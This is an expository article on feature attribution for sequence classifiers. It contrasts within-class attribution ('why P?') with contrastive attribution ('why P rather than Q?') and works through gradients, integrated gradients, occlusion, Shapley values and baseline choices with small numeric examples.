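# Feature attribution within and between classes in sequence classifiers

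## Sequence classifiers and the questions an explanation can answer

A sequence classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an ordered input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters do this with emails, hospital software with heart recordings, and genomics models with stretches of DNA, for instance to predict whether a particular protein will bind there. Many of these classifiers are neural networks, and people can't tell directly from a network's weights why it made a particular decision. Feature attribution partly addresses this problem by giving each part of the input a number for how much it raised or lowered a chosen output of the model.

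An explanation depends on which output one chooses to explain. The most important words can differ between "Why did the model pick dentist?" and "Why did the model pick dentist rather than surgeon?", even though the questions sound similar. What the model relies on for dentists in general is a third question, which can't be answered from a single input.

### Sequences, features and scores

Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, describe sequential data as an ordered collection in which each step has one or more values. In text, the steps are tokens, the words or word fragments into which software splits a passage. A time series is a sequence of measurements at successive time steps. A stock price has one number per step, and so one channel, while a bedside monitor that logs heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen together has three. DNA is a string over four letters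 (A, C, G and T), and a protein is a string over twenty amino acids.

A feature is any part of such an input that the analyst chooses to assign credit to, whether a token, a time step, a channel, or a short stretch of the sequence. *Progressive Inference* (2024), which presents a method for explaining language models used as classifiers, defines the task formally. A model f maps n features to scores for k classes, and an attribution method returns n numbers, φ₁ to φₙ, that reflect each feature's influence on the prediction. The n features may be single tokens or groups of tokens such as words and sentences. Every attribution also assumes a baseline that represents the feature's absence, such as a blank token or a flat stretch of signal.

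The last step inside a typical neural classifier is simple. As Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) set out in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, an encoder turns the input into a vector, and a final linear layer multiplies that vector by one row of weights per class. Each product is a logit, the raw score of its class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

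p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all classes j,

where z(c) is the logit of class c. Only the gaps between logits affect the result. If every logit rises by the same amount, every exponential grows by the same factor, the factor cancels, and the probabilities stay where they were.

### Three words and three classes

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate their argument with the biography of a doctor who specialises in oral surgery. They ask why a classifier would label the doctor a dentist, why a dentist rather than an accountant, and why a dentist rather than a surgeon. The relevant words change with the question. For a simpler example, suppose a model reads the three words "licensed clinic teeth" and scores the same three occupations. The model is additive, meaning that each occupation's logit is the sum of a fixed contribution from each word.

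| | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| licensed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| clinic | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| teeth | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Logit** | 3.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Probability** | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Within-class attribution explains one class's score without comparing it with any other class's ("why P?"). For dentist, the attributions are in the first column. "Clinic" ranks first with 2.0, more than half of the total, and "teeth" ranks second.

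Contrastive attribution explains why the model prefers one class over another ("why P rather than Q?"), so it compares columns. "Clinic" adds 2.0 to both dentist and surgeon, so it doesn't contribute to the difference between them, and neither does "licensed". "Teeth" accounts for the entire gap of 1.5 between the two logits. Deleting words confirms this. Without "clinic", the probability of dentist falls to 0.63, but its ratio to the probability of surgeon stays the same, at about 4.5. Deleting "teeth" instead leaves the two classes tied at 0.49 each.

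"Clinic" is shared evidence here because it raises the scores of several classes and does little to separate them. Whether it is shared depends on the alternative class, however. Against accountant, "clinic" separates the classes better than any other word, with a gap of 3.0 out of 4.0. "Licensed" is the extreme case of shared evidence, since it has a positive within-class attribution for all three occupations but deleting it changes no probability.

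A class-level summary describes what the model uses for a class across many sequences. In *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) built one for a classifier of web pages by averaging word attributions over many documents. For the class of interactive discussions, the highest-scoring words were "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer". Averaging alone does not make a summary contrastive. If most dentists' biographies resembled the three-word example, "clinic" would still have the highest average within-class attribution for dentists, and also for surgeons.

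### One label, several meanings

Authors use "class-specific" and "class-level" in differing senses, and a reader who moves between papers can easily take one kind of explanation for another.

*TensorLens* (2026), a study of transformers (the neural networks behind today's language models), calls any attribution that targets a chosen output class "class-specific", as opposed to a "class-agnostic" account of the model's processing in general. It illustrates the term with the question of why a model predicted "cat" over "dog". That question is contrastive, but the methods it lists usually explain one class's score. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also uses "class-specific" in the broad sense when describing Grad-CAM, a heat-map method that combines a network layer's internal features with its gradients. It cautions that some layer-wise relevance propagation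 methods, which pass credit backwards from the output to the input, are class-agnostic in practice even though they start from a particular class.

Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022) use a stricter definition in *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*. They call a saliency map, which shows the attributions along the sequence, class-specific only if it gives high importance to time steps that matter uniquely to the predicted class. In their example, a classifier sorts heartbeats into heart attack, cardiac arrest and normal. The maps for the three classes overlap over much of the signal, and only a burst in the middle sets heart attack apart. The whole dentist column of the table is class-specific in the broad sense, but only "teeth" meets the strict definition.

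The meaning of "class-level" varies even more. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which deals with images, uses the term for how specific the category is. "Why husky?" is a class-level question and "Why dog?" is a group-level one, though both concern a single image. *Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) uses it for features pooled over all the training examples that a model assigns to a class, which comes close to a class-level summary. "Within-class" also has an older meaning in statistics. Within-class variance, as in *On Intra-Class Variance for Deep Learning of Classifiers* (2019), measures how widely the members of a class scatter around their mean, not how much each feature contributes to a score.

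### Fact and foil

The distinction between "why P?" and "why P rather than Q?" comes from philosophy. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) traces the first full case for this distinction to Alan Garfinkel, who retold a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

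Machine learning has adopted the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact" for the event that happened (P) and "foil" for the alternative (Q). In *Making a Difference*, Lipton notes that a cause can explain an event relative to one foil but not another. Suppose Johnson, who does particularly well at high altitude, wins a race there. The altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams won if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. Likewise, "clinic" may explain a prediction when the foil is accountant but not when it is surgeon. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, which Miller quotes, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

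People prefer to ask in this form partly because they mostly seek explanations when they expected something else, and the foil is whatever they expected. The psychologist Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, goes further and holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". On this account, people treat the factor that differs between the actual case and the imagined one as the explanation, and leave the shared factors in the background. Asking this way also saves effort. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke. A complete list of causes would include much that the car needs to run at all, whereas an explanation of why it smokes rather than running normally leads towards the fault.

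People often leave the foil unstated. Miller's earlier review of the social science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), uses the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing explanation techniques commonly use the closest alternative outcome as the foil, which may not be the one the person had in mind. In the running example, the closest alternative is surgeon, so someone who expected accountant would learn about "teeth" when the word they needed was "clinic".

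Not everyone accepts that explanation is always contrastive. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" Lipton's race is a fairly convincing reply: if Johnson's victory simply excluded everyone else's, an explanation that worked against Christie would work against Williams too. A more modest objection from Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom Miller's review discusses, seems harder to dismiss. They deny that every plain question has an implicit foil. Some people are curious how a fact fits into the world and want the whole causal chain. An auditor who needs to know everything that raised the dentist score wants this kind of explanation, and within-class attribution is the right tool for it.

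### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can address the right question and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. A passer-by asked which of the three words points to a dentist would surely say "teeth". A heat map of the dentist logit with "teeth" at the top would be highly plausible but unfaithful, because "clinic" contributes twice as much.

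Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is convincing but false. They also do not accept improved human performance as evidence of faithfulness. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions with better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about the model's reasoning. Human approval can't establish faithfulness either, since people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

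They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read loses information, so someone can always find an input where it is wrong. It is therefore more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both this graded view and the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Whether the two conflict is less clear. Many researchers assume a trade-off, but *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared explanation methods on several language tasks and concluded that one method might do well on both. However, it measured plausibility against explanations written by GPT-4, so the result is limited evidence of what human readers find plausible.

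A faithful explanation may still be useless to the reader. In a second paper from 2020, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg examined models that first select some words and then classify from those words alone. The selected words are faithful by construction, but the selector can encode the answer in the pattern of its choices. On a news task with four topics, a separate classifier that saw only which positions one such model had selected matched the model's decision 41% of the time, against 25% by chance. The pattern therefore carried information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the model exploited it. An unstated foil can mislead readers in a more ordinary way. The dentist column is an exactly faithful account of the dentist logit, but a reader who silently compares dentist with surgeon will wrongly conclude that "clinic"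 decided between them.

### What is special about sequences

Unlike real sequence classifiers, the three-word model ignores word order, so shuffling its words leaves every logit unchanged. "A dentist, formerly a surgeon" and "a surgeon, formerly a dentist" contain the same words but describe different people, so a good classifier must respond to order, and a word's contribution then depends on its neighbours. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption holds exactly for the additive model but not for a network that processes "not" together with the word after it.

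Neighbouring positions in a sequence also tend to be related. One reading in a heart recording means little without those around it, so Doddaiah and colleagues favour maps that highlight unbroken stretches. They acknowledge that smoothing importance across neighbours can conflict with fidelity to what the classifier does at each step. The size of the unit being scored matters too. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) tested four attribution methods with different input types and feature sizes, comparing models from separate training runs on the same data. The models agreed on the vast majority of inputs, but their attributions generally agreed poorly, and reliability was acceptable in only a few conditions. Part of that disagreement may reflect real differences between the models, since two networks can reach the same label from different cues.

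Biographies can range from twenty words to two thousand, and raw attributions are hard to compare between short and long texts. Rönnqvist and colleagues rescale the scores within each document before averaging across documents.

The patterns in sequences can also appear at different positions. In a table of data, each column keeps its meaning from row to row, so Jemaa and colleagues, who work with records of network traffic, can collect the values of one column over a whole class and report their typical range. Position 40 of a sequence has no such fixed meaning. The word "teeth" may appear at the start of one biography and the end of another, and a binding site may sit anywhere in a stretch of DNA. Averaging attributions position by position would therefore blur the patterns that matter. In text, attributions can be averaged by word instead, because a word is recognisable wherever it appears.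 Sensor recordings have no such ready-made units, so someone must first decide which bumps in the signal count as the same pattern.

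## Attributing one class's score to the parts of a sequence

Averaging attributions over a class requires first computing them for single sequences. Four general methods for doing this are gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values. They all return the same numbers on the three-word dentist example, but on a phrase as short as "not good", their results differ on whether "good" counts for or against the class.

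### Gradients

The gradient of a logit with respect to a feature is the rate at which the logit changes when the feature changes slightly. Of the four methods, this one takes the least compute, because a single backward pass yields the gradients for all features at once. A token can't change slightly, so the method uses gradients with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. Combining these gradients, for example by adding them up, gives the token's attribution.

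Early saliency maps for deep networks, from 2013, used the absolute value of the gradient. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) points out that this hides whether a feature is evidence for or against the class. A later variant, gradient × input, keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.

Both versions fail where the model's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets zero attribution, even though it produced the entire rise. The problem also occurs where the curve is nearly flat. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a feature raises the output by 0.993 while its gradient is only 0.034.

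### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts at a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the chosen output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full rise.

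The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. At any point on the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of gradient times distance, and adding up this rate over the whole path gives the total change. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the right total, and they advise checking this sum and adding steps if it is off. Economists have used the same formula since 1974, under the name Aumann–Shapley, to divide the cost of a project among the people who benefit from it.

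To apply the method to the dentist example, we can treat each word as a variable that goes from 0 (blank) to 1 (present). The dentist logit is then 0.5 × licensed + 2.0 × clinic + 1.0 × teeth. The gradient for "clinic" is 2.0 everywhere on the path, so its attribution is 2.0. Likewise, "teeth" gets 1.0 and "licensed" gets 0.5. The three attributions sum to 3.5, which is the logit of the full text minus the blank text's logit of 0.

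### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature with a baseline value and records how far the score falls:

φᵢ = F(x) − F(x with feature i replaced)

Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on classifiers without gradients. Jin and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2008 and 2009, before it was used in deep learning. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to neural networks in 2014 by sliding a patch across images. In 2016, Li and colleagues erased parts of a network's input representations.

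In the dentist example, removing "clinic" lowers the logit from 3.5 to 1.5, so its attribution is again 2.0. If we explain the probability instead, "teeth" ranks above "clinic", at 0.32 against 0.18, because the softmax also depends on the other classes' logits. An attribution of a probability is therefore partly an implicit comparison with all the other classes. Many papers explain probabilities, including *TIMING* (2025), which adapts integrated gradients to time series. The rest of this section uses logits unless otherwise noted.

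Occlusion suits sequences that have a natural symbol for "unknown". *UDSMProt* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) classified proteins by function and replaced their amino acids one after another with X, the letter for an unknown amino acid. One test protein has several variants, and the one that doesn't work as an enzyme differs from the others towards the end of its sequence. Integrated gradients and occlusion both highlighted this stretch, occlusion more clearly, but this is a single case.

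### Shapley values

Occlusion removes one feature at a time from an otherwise complete input, so it can underestimate the importance of redundant features. Suppose a biography contains both "dental" and "teeth", and either word is enough for the full dentist score. Removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so both words get an attribution of zero.

Shapley values avoid this by testing each feature in many contexts. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a classifier, one starts from the baseline and adds the features one at a time in some order, noting how much the score changes as each arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

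φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)], with the sum running over all orders of the n features,

where S is the set of features that come before i in a given order and v(S) is the model's score when only those features are present. With "dental" and "teeth", whichever word comes first gets the full credit, so each ends up with half.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each. An exact answer requires the score of every subset of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond 20 features. In practice, researchers average over a random sample of orders. Halving the typical sampling error takes four times as many orders.

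Each sampled order needs about one model evaluation per feature. For a text of 1,000 tokens, 100 sampled orders therefore take about 100,000 evaluations, whereas occlusion takes roughly 1,000 evaluations and integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this amount of computation limits the use of SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, on long texts. Grouping tokens into sentences, or time steps into segments, reduces the computation but makes the explanation coarser.

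### Where the methods part

The four methods agree on the dentist example because that model is additive. A model that handles negation is not. Suppose a classifier of reviews gives the positive class a logit of 2 for "good", 0 for "not", 0 for a blank text and −1 for "not good". Written with switches, the logit is 2 × good − 3 × good × not. The methods then explain "not good" as follows:

| | good | not | Sum |
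|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient × input** | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| **Occlusion** | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| **Shapley values** | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Occlusion counts "good" as evidence against the positive class because removing it raises the score from −1 to 0, the score of "not" alone. Shapley values average a word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is 0.5. Integrated gradients also give 0.5, by switching on both words gradually and together. Only these last two methods give attributions that add up to −1, the difference in score between the phrase and a blank text. Attributions from occlusion and the gradient don't, because they count the interaction between the words twice, once for each word.

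Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number, because raising the second would not change the output anywhere on the path. Shapley values assign half to each number. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right, because the two methods divide the same total by different rules and the model alone doesn't determine which rule is better.

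### What stands for an absent feature

All of these methods except the plain gradient compare the input with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. In integrated gradients, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any feature that equals its baseline value, so that feature gets no credit, however heavily the model relies on it. If the baseline for "not good" keeps "not" and blanks only "good", integrated gradients assign −1 to "good" and 0 to "not". If the baseline keeps "good" instead, "not" gets −3 and "good" gets 0. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar two-feature example and conclude that such answers are all valid relative to their baselines. They also cite evidence that switching the baseline from zeros to the mean can flip the sign of most attributions.

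Researchers have used four main baselines for text:

- **Zeros.** Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, on the grounds that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They acknowledge that it doesn't correspond to any valid text.
- **Mask tokens.** Some language models learn by filling in words hidden behind a special mask token, so they have seen it stand for missing information countless times. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this baseline for that reason.
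- **Padding.** This is the filler that brings short texts up to a common length. The same paper warns that models trained only to predict the next token never learned to read padding or zeros as an absence of information.
- **The mean.** This is the average of all the embeddings in the model's vocabulary or data. It is typical in a numerical sense but need not resemble any actual word.

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested all four baselines on a model that rates how goal-directed a text is. They left the markers for the start and end of the text unchanged in every baseline so that these markers could not receive credit. They also looked for a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, because the attributions then add up to the prediction.

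With sensor recordings, different baselines isolate different properties of the signal. Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, trained a network to recognise structural damage to a beam from 37 pressure sensors on the wing section mounted on it. Their first baseline sets every reading to zero, to represent no wind load or vibration. The second removes each sensor's constant offset but keeps the fluctuations, so only the offset can receive credit. The third replaces each signal with its mean, so only the fluctuations can receive credit. With the zero baseline, the explanation of one recording from an undamaged beam concentrated on three neighbouring sensors at the wing's leading edge. Two mostly favoured the predicted class and the third mostly counted against it.

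*Beyond Attention* (2026) shows how much the baseline can determine the result. Its model takes a sample of gut bacteria as input, in the form of a list of species with their abundances. The baseline sets the abundances to zero but keeps the species, so species identity gets exactly zero attribution by construction. This baseline is reasonable for a study of abundance, but a reader who didn't know about it might conclude that the model ignores which species are present.

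### A baseline built from class prototypes

A recording full of zeros may look like nothing the classifier has ever seen. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, propose replacing it with an average of class prototypes. They average the training series of each class c into a prototype p(c), and then average the prototypes:

b = (1/k) × Σ p(c), with the sum running over all k classes.

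If every class has the same number of series, b is the mean of the dataset. Otherwise, it differs from the mean because it weights all classes equally, whatever their size. A possible weakness is that averaging position by position blurs the series, which may leave b almost as featureless as all zeros in some datasets.

drXAI is a method for shrinking datasets so that slow classifiers can train on them. It first trains a fast classifier, Hydra, and explains Hydra's predictions on a sample of the training data, using either occlusion or sampled Shapley values. It then ranks the channels or time windows by their attributions and keeps those above the point where the ranked scores level off. Finally, three slower classifiers train on the reduced data.

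They first tested this on artificial data in which they knew the right answer. In one task, 20 of 40 channels could carry the waves that determined the class. In the other, a single channel had 20,000 time steps and only the first 10,000 mattered.

| Baseline and method | Useful channels kept (of 20) | Accuracy | Useful time steps kept (of 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, occlusion | 19 | 0.735 | 9,000 | 0.850 |
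| Prototypes, Shapley | 9 | 0.658 | 10,000 | 0.882 |
| Zeros, occlusion | 4 | 0.586 | 6,000 | 0.801 |
| Zeros, Shapley | 2 | 0.555 | 3,000 | 0.608 |

No version kept any useless channels or time steps, but the prototype baseline found far more of the useful ones. Changing the baseline had a larger effect than changing the attribution method.

The advantage mostly disappeared on real data. Across four datasets with many channels, prototypes gave higher mean accuracy than zeros with Shapley sampling (0.692 against 0.666) but lower accuracy with occlusion (0.665 against 0.689). Serramazza and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mainly to one dataset, recordings of people doing a military press. They could also discard more of the data with zeros (89%) than with prototypes (80% to 82%).

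On five datasets with long single-channel recordings, they report a "big margin" in favour of prototypes. However, one classifier ran out of memory on the zero-baseline versions of the dataset with the longest recordings. With occlusion, the accuracies in their appendix average 0.766 for prototypes and 0.765 for zeros over the other 14 combinations of dataset and classifier. With Shapley sampling, the averages are 0.753 and 0.745. In their conclusion, they describe the overall improvement as marginal. The accuracies also measure whether the rankings are useful for selecting data, so they are weaker evidence about whether each attribution is faithful to Hydra.

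### How the methods compare in recent work

No method is clearly best in recent comparisons. Aghababaei and colleagues chose integrated gradients over three alternatives for its combination of precision and speed. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a language model through its most influential tokens, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the three gradient methods it tried. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion for large language models. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gave nearly all the credit to the first few tokens, probably because these models direct a lot of attention to the start of a text whatever it contains.

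These findings conflict less than they appear to. *GrAInS* found that integrated gradients did better than two simpler gradient methods, but it could still perform poorly. *Jacobian Scopes* also accepts that the method can work when the path from baseline to input stays close to the model's training data. A classifier with a trained mask token meets this condition more easily than a model that only predicts the next word.

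Attribution methods often disagree, and agreement between them does not necessarily mean they are right. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that much of this disagreement comes from different baselines and definitions, and that a disagreement is informative only when two methods use the same ones.

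Even agreement between attribution methods may not be good evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input with the effects of directly changing features inside a language model. Methods that agreed more with each other did not necessarily agree more with those effects. The attributions also did well above chance at picking up sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but failed to locate deletions. The features were internal ones rather than words, so the result may not carry over fully to attributions of tokens. Other researchers rank methods by replacing the highest-scoring parts of the input with zeros or means and measuring how much this harms the prediction. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer et al., 2025) examines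 this type of test for time series.

### What one class's score reveals and conceals

A within-class attribution can show what counts for and against a class, which can reveal both sensible and bad rules in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The model associated "how many" with numeric answers, but it also associated the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions. Strodthoff and colleagues found that their protein classifier relied on a pattern of four amino acids, DEAH, to recognise one class of enzymes. Biologists already knew this pattern, which makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers present it as an example and leave a statistical analysis to future work.

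The sign of an attribution matters because it shows whether a feature raised or lowered the class's score. *TIMING* lists many methods for time series that report only how important a feature is, including several that learn a mask over the recording. Such a method would mark both "good" and "not" as important in a negative review without showing the direction of either word's effect.

Signed attributions still don't show how features act together. In the "not good" example, "not" scores 0 on its own and affects the total only by reversing "good", but integrated gradients give it −1.5, as if it were a negative word. An accurate description needs a third number: 2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −3 for the pair. Extensions of integrated gradients and Shapley values can assign credit to pairs in this way, but a text of 1,000 tokens has almost 500,000 pairs, too many for anyone to read.

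A within-class attribution also can't show whether the same evidence supports other classes. The DEAH map explains the score of one enzyme class, but the DEAH pattern might also raise the scores of other classes, as "clinic" does for both dentist and surgeon. A separate map for every class helps only if the maps differ visibly, and Jin and colleagues note that maps from some gradient-based methods for images can look much alike. Even when the maps differ, the reader has to subtract one from another by eye to see what separates two classes.

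## Attributing the choice of one class over another

The difference between two classes' logits determines which of the two scores higher. An attribution method can explain this difference as easily as it explains a single score, so nobody has to compare the two classes by subtracting their attribution maps by eye.

### The logit difference

For a fact P and a foil Q, the output to explain is

d(x) = z(P) − z(Q)

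In the softmax, p(P) and p(Q) have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio, leaving p(P) / p(Q) = exp(z(P) − z(Q)). The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, however many other classes there are.

Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values are all linear in the output, so the attribution of a difference equals the difference of the attributions:

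φᵢ(P rather than Q) = φᵢ(P) − φᵢ(Q)

With occlusion, for example, the fall in the gap when a word disappears is the fall in one logit minus the fall in the other. Subtracting the columns of the dentist table gives:

| | Dentist rather than surgeon | Dentist rather than accountant |
|---|---|---|
| licensed | 0 | 0 |
| clinic | 0 | 3.0 |
| teeth | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| **Sum** | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Exponentiating these numbers gives the factor by which each word multiplies the odds. "Teeth" multiplies the odds of dentist against surgeon by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, and "clinic" multiplies those of dentist against accountant by about 20.

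The subtraction has to come before any rescaling or taking of absolute values. Many tools rescale each map before drawing it, for instance so that its values sum to one. "Clinic" contributes 2.0 to both classes, but after this rescaling it would score 0.57 for dentist (2.0 out of 3.5) and 1.0 for surgeon (2.0 out of 2.0), and the difference would wrongly suggest that it favours surgeon. Taking absolute values causes a similar problem. "Teeth" contributes 1.0 to dentist and −0.5 to surgeon, a difference of 1.5 that shrinks to 0.5 without the signs.

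Linearity also reduces the number of contrasts to compute. A classifier with 27 occupations has 351 possible pairs, but the 26 contrasts with one fixed class determine all the others. In the table above, subtracting the first column from the second gives the attributions for surgeon rather than accountant, which are 0 for "licensed", 3.0 for "clinic" and −0.5 for "teeth".

A binary classifier with a single output needs no subtraction. For example, a spam filter may use a sigmoid function to turn its one output into the probability of spam. Wang and Wang (2022) prove in *Why Not Other Classes?* that, for a linear model trained by gradient descent, the weights of the single output are equivalent to the difference between the two sets of weights in a two-output softmax model. An attribution of the single output is therefore already contrastive, whereas explaining the decision of a two-output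 model requires both logits.

### Why a single logit is ambiguous

Suppose someone adds the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit of a trained classifier. Since the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, no probability changes for any input. The within-class attribution of P does change, because it now includes the attribution of g:

φᵢ(z(P) + g) = φᵢ(z(P)) + φᵢ(g)

The contrast stays the same, because g appears in both logits and drops out of their difference.

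In the dentist example, let g be −3 whenever the text contains "clinic" and 0 otherwise. The contribution of "clinic" falls from 2.0 to −1.0 for dentist and surgeon, and from −1.0 to −4.0 for accountant. A within-class map of dentist would then show "clinic" as evidence against dentist, but the altered model gives the same probabilities as the original for the full text and for any part of it. The contribution of "clinic" to the choice of dentist over surgeon is still 0, and its contribution to the choice of dentist over accountant is still 3.0.

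Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this argument for gradients. They note that since g can be any function, someone could give the logit gradients any structure without affecting the classifier's decisions. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a way to alter a convolutional network so that all the logits depend strongly on the units at one corner of the last pooling layer, but the probabilities don't change. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out the same weakness in class activation maps, which use a class's output weights directly. Adding a constant to every class's weight for one internal feature can brighten or dim the regions where that feature is active, and subtracting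 a constant can make highlighted regions disappear.

These alterations are deliberate, and ordinary networks often have sensible-looking logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation that treats the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised estimate of how common the input is among examples of that class. On this reading, a classifier contains an implicit model of its data, and the gradient of a logit shows what would make the input more typical of the class. They tested the idea on small photographs from 100 categories by training networks to bring this implicit model closer to the real data. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main experiment. Moving the implicit model away from the data had the opposite effect on the gradients.

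The logits of an ordinary trained network are real quantities that someone may want to explain, so "meaningless" is too strong a word here. But the network's decisions alone don't determine its logits. Two classifiers can give identical probabilities for every input and still have different within-class attributions, and no test based on probabilities could show which attribution is better. Contrasts avoid this ambiguity, but not every kind of instability. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradients of a classifier's loss, which depend on the probabilities, can differ considerably between models with similar losses.

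### Contrasting with all other classes

Sometimes nobody has a particular foil in mind and the question is "why P rather than anything else?" Wang and Wang compare three ways to answer it. Each starts with the within-class attribution of the target class t and subtracts some combination of the others:

- Mean contrast: φᵢ(t) − (1/(k − 1)) × Σ φᵢ(s)
- Max contrast: φᵢ(t) − φᵢ(s*), where s* is the other class with the highest logit
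- Weighted contrast: φᵢ(t) − Σ αₛ φᵢ(s), where αₛ = exp(z(s)) / Σ exp(z(j))

All the sums run over the k − 1 classes other than t. The weights αₛ are a softmax over the same classes, so likelier alternatives to t get more weight. When the target is dentist, surgeon has a weight of 0.92 and accountant 0.08.

| | Mean | Max | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| licensed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| clinic | 1.50 | 0 | 0.23 |
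| teeth | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

In each case the subtracted weights sum to one, so a function added to every logit still cancels. The mean contrast puts "clinic" first because it gives accountant, with a probability of 1%, the same weight as surgeon. The max contrast gives accountant no weight. The weighted contrast is close to the max contrast here, but attributes slightly more to "clinic" because that word rules out accountant.

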